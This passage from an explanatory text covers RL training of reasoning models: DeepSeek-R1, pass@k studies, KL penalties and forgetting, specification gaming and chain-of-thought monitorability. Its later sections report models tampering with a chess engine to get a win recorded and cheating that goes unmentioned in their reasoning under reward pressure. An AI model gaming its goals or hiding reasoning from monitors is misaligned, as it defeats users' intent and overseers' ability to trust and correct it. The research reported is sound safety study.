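DeepSeek restored a human style to its public model, DeepSeek-R1. Annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational tone, and a language model rewrote more in the same way. The developers fine-tuned the pretrained model on several thousand of these examples, then alternated RL with further imitation. The table shows percentage scores on two mathematics competitions, an instruction-following test, and a comparison of general answers judged by another model.

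| Model | AIME | Chinese competition | Instructions | General answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| After imitating the rewritten reasoning | 59.0 | 58.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After RL with the language reward | 74.0 | 73.9 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After more imitation | 78.1 | 77.3 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| Final R1 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The second model had not yet had any RL, so readability did not cause the drop between the first two rows. It had imitated a few thousand examples and already scored far above the pretrained model's 15.6% on the AIME. The final model matches R1-Zero on the AIME but scores nine points lower on the Chinese competition. Readable reasoning may have caused some of that gap, but the two models differ in too many other ways to tell.

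R1 often uses "I" in its reasoning, whereas R1-Zero tended to use "we" or avoid the first person. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that this friendlier style may lead users to trust the model too much, and attributes the style to the developers' design choices rather than to human-like intelligence. A human style that developers add this way is poor evidence of how the model reaches its answers.

The last stage of RL also used a reward model for helpfulness. In one test, the reward model's score kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. The developers therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps.

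### New abilities or better use of old ones?

AlphaGo Zero started from random play, so all its skill came from self-play, whereas R1-Zero started from a model pretrained on a great deal of mathematics. RL may mainly have trained R1-Zero to use what it had already learned.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, *pass@k*, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a set. Its pass@1 is 5%, but its pass@128 is over 99%. If RL produces a model that always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest, both figures are 60%. The RL model is far more useful for a single attempt, but it can solve fewer of the problems.

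Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models did better when both had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL-trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, RL raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell.

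With so many attempts, a model could reach a correct answer by faulty reasoning. The researchers therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved. On a set of school-level problems, each model had solved 25 of these. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25, and the RL-trained model for 23. Lucky guesses therefore don't explain the result on these problems. They are also unlikely in programming, where a wrong solution rarely passes every test.

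They also measured how likely the base model was to write the RL-trained model's answers, and found that these answers resembled the ones the base model was most likely to write. This check covered only two problems, so the results with many attempts are stronger evidence that RL mostly promoted existing solutions.

This resembles the near misses that Miłosz and colleagues' chess network learned to correct. Both policies learned only from their own choices, whereas AlphaGo Zero's network also learned from better moves that its tree search found.

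Imitating a stronger model can also teach a model solutions it would not find by itself. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning beat its base model at every number of attempts tested.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that RL can extend reasoning beyond the base model if the training follows a curriculum, usually from easier problems to harder ones. This could work by making successes on hard problems common enough to learn from. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 answers has only a 1.6% chance of containing a success. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate to one in 50, the chance becomes 28%.

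The models Yue and colleagues tested were also small by current standards, and some received little RL training. One of the programming models trained for 832 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. The researchers leave open whether much more training, or tasks where a model acts and receives feedback over many turns, would produce new abilities. Their results apply to the methods of early 2025 and don't show a limit on RL in general.

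### Variety and the KL penalty

A KL penalty that anchors a model to its base model should preserve the base model's variety, but many developers have stopped using one. Yue and colleagues left it out of their main comparison of RL methods, following two earlier projects that did so to avoid restricting what the model could learn. When they added a penalty with a weight of 0.001, pass@1 hardly changed but pass@128 was much lower. The theory of anchored policies doesn't predict this drop. GX-Chen and colleagues' analysis suggests that such a small weight would do little to preserve variety, but not that it would reduce it. This single comparison at one weight shows only that adding a KL penalty doesn't guarantee variety.

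Less random sampling can't fully explain the loss either. The researchers raised the temperature of the RL-trained model until its output was as varied as the base model's. With many attempts per problem, it then solved slightly more problems than before, but still fewer than the base model.

Even without a KL penalty, a model trained with RL can stay fairly close to its starting point. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared RL with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model imitates example answers, by training 3-billion-parameter language models on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. The RL reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. When both methods reached the same performance on the new task, the RL-trained models kept nearly all their performance on unrelated tests, while the fine-tuned models lost much of theirs.

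Suppose a base model solves a problem by algebra 20% of the time and with a diagram 5% of the time, and otherwise gets it wrong. Among policies that are always right, the closest to the base model in reverse KL uses algebra 80% of the time and a diagram 20%, which keeps the original ratio. Its divergence from the base model is ln 4, or about 1.4. A model that instead imitates examples that all use diagrams is also always right, but its divergence is ln 20, or about 3.0.

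Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under idealized conditions, RL with a success-or-failure reward ends at the policy closest to the base model among those that always succeed. If the base model solves a problem with probability p, that policy's divergence from it is −ln p. The divergence is only 6.9 for a problem the base model solves once in 1,000 attempts, even if the answer runs to thousands of tokens. A model can therefore become much more capable while its total divergence remains small.

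In the experiments, divergence from the base model on the new task predicted how much a model forgot, accounting for 96% of the variation in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. RL's advantage came from learning from the model's own answers. A version that learned only from its correct answers did about as well as one that also learned from its mistakes. In the image experiment, fine-tuning on examples chosen to be as close as possible to the base model caused even less forgetting than RL.

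The collapsed runs of GX-Chen and colleagues showed that real training may not reach the ideal end point. R1-Zero's mixing of languages is another kind of drift, which unrelated tests of knowledge might not detect. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know whether their finding holds for the largest models.

RL tends to keep a model close to its base model, which protects what the model already knows but makes it hard to learn solutions that the base model almost never produces. Imitating a stronger teacher can supply those solutions, but with a greater risk of erasing other skills.

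### Winning at chess without playing it

The chess programs discussed so far could only choose among legal moves. A language model working on a computer can also run commands and edit files, so it may have other ways to get a win recorded. Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) told reasoning models to beat a chess engine, and some of the models sometimes interfered with the game instead of playing it.

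This is *specification gaming*, which means meeting the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. The result is still recorded as a win, but the model no longer aims to win by the rules. People who ask for a win at chess don't normally state that the opponent's program must be left alone.

It isn't clear from the behaviour why a model does this. It may take the instruction literally, or it may recognize what the person wanted and pursue the score anyway. Interference may also be the only way to succeed if the engine is too strong to beat with legal moves.

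Later research links such behaviour to RL more directly. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found it in reasoning models from all the leading AI companies. Using RL to train models to reason and letting them reason for longer both increased it substantially. Common safeguards applied during use reduced it but did not eliminate it. However, in most of the test tasks, at least one model rarely cheated, so a strong reasoning model need not cheat in every task.

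The study couldn't determine how much of the gaming came from tricks that had earned reward during training and how much from the general style of reasoning that RL produces. Developers could address the first cause by fixing the faulty training tasks, but the second might lead a model to look for loopholes elsewhere even if every training task were scored perfectly.

### Reasoning that people can read

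A model's written reasoning, or *chain of thought*, could reveal a plan to cheat before the model carries it out. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning needed for the answer). R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning, which made the text less legible. Coverage is poor when a model solves a hard problem without writing out the steps. Text can score well on both measures and still not reflect how the model reached its answer.

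*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that more RL could make reasoning drift away from legible text, since the training relies less on human writing. It also warned that rewarding answers that look good may indirectly change the reasoning, because the same network writes both.

RL is only part of the explanation. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, examined how well models perform without written reasoning and how well they can control what their reasoning shows. Models did better without written reasoning when their base models had lower *perplexity*, meaning they predicted text better. Some changes to the network's design also improved performance without written reasoning. RL and training on text written by models could increase models' control over their reasoning. OpenAI calls its measures of both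 abilities imperfect, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, so a model with lower perplexity predicts the text better. A model that imitates text better can apparently do more of its thinking without writing it down. Similarly, the chess network that learned to predict the choices of Leela's search plays very strongly in a single pass, without running a search. Readable reasoning may therefore decline even if developers keep a model close to its pretrained version, because the pretrained version itself needs to write less.

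draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and performance without written reasoning. Models with better perplexity also tend to be newer and larger, so the correlation doesn't establish that perplexity itself is the cause. The post asks all leading developers to publish both figures.

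The evidence is mixed on how training affects models' control over their written reasoning. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling it and got worse with more training after pretraining. The later study found that RL can have the opposite effect. Both results could be right if the effect depends on what the RL rewards.

In one Google experiment, RL made cheating harder to see mainly when the reward also acted on the reasoning text that would have revealed it. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run in which the reward put direct pressure on the reasoning text. Signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%, while words about cheating in the reasoning fell by 61%. The share of cheating that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable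 run where the reward could not depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before.

Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that safety researchers believe OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote the 2025 warning, which asked developers to report such changes. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

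Developers can also train models to be easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that makes a model's written reasoning more informative about what it will do. On three benchmarks, the method helped monitors predict safety-related behaviour, whether the monitors read the model's text or its internal activity. For oversight, what the reasoning reveals may matter more than whether it sounds like a person thinking aloud.
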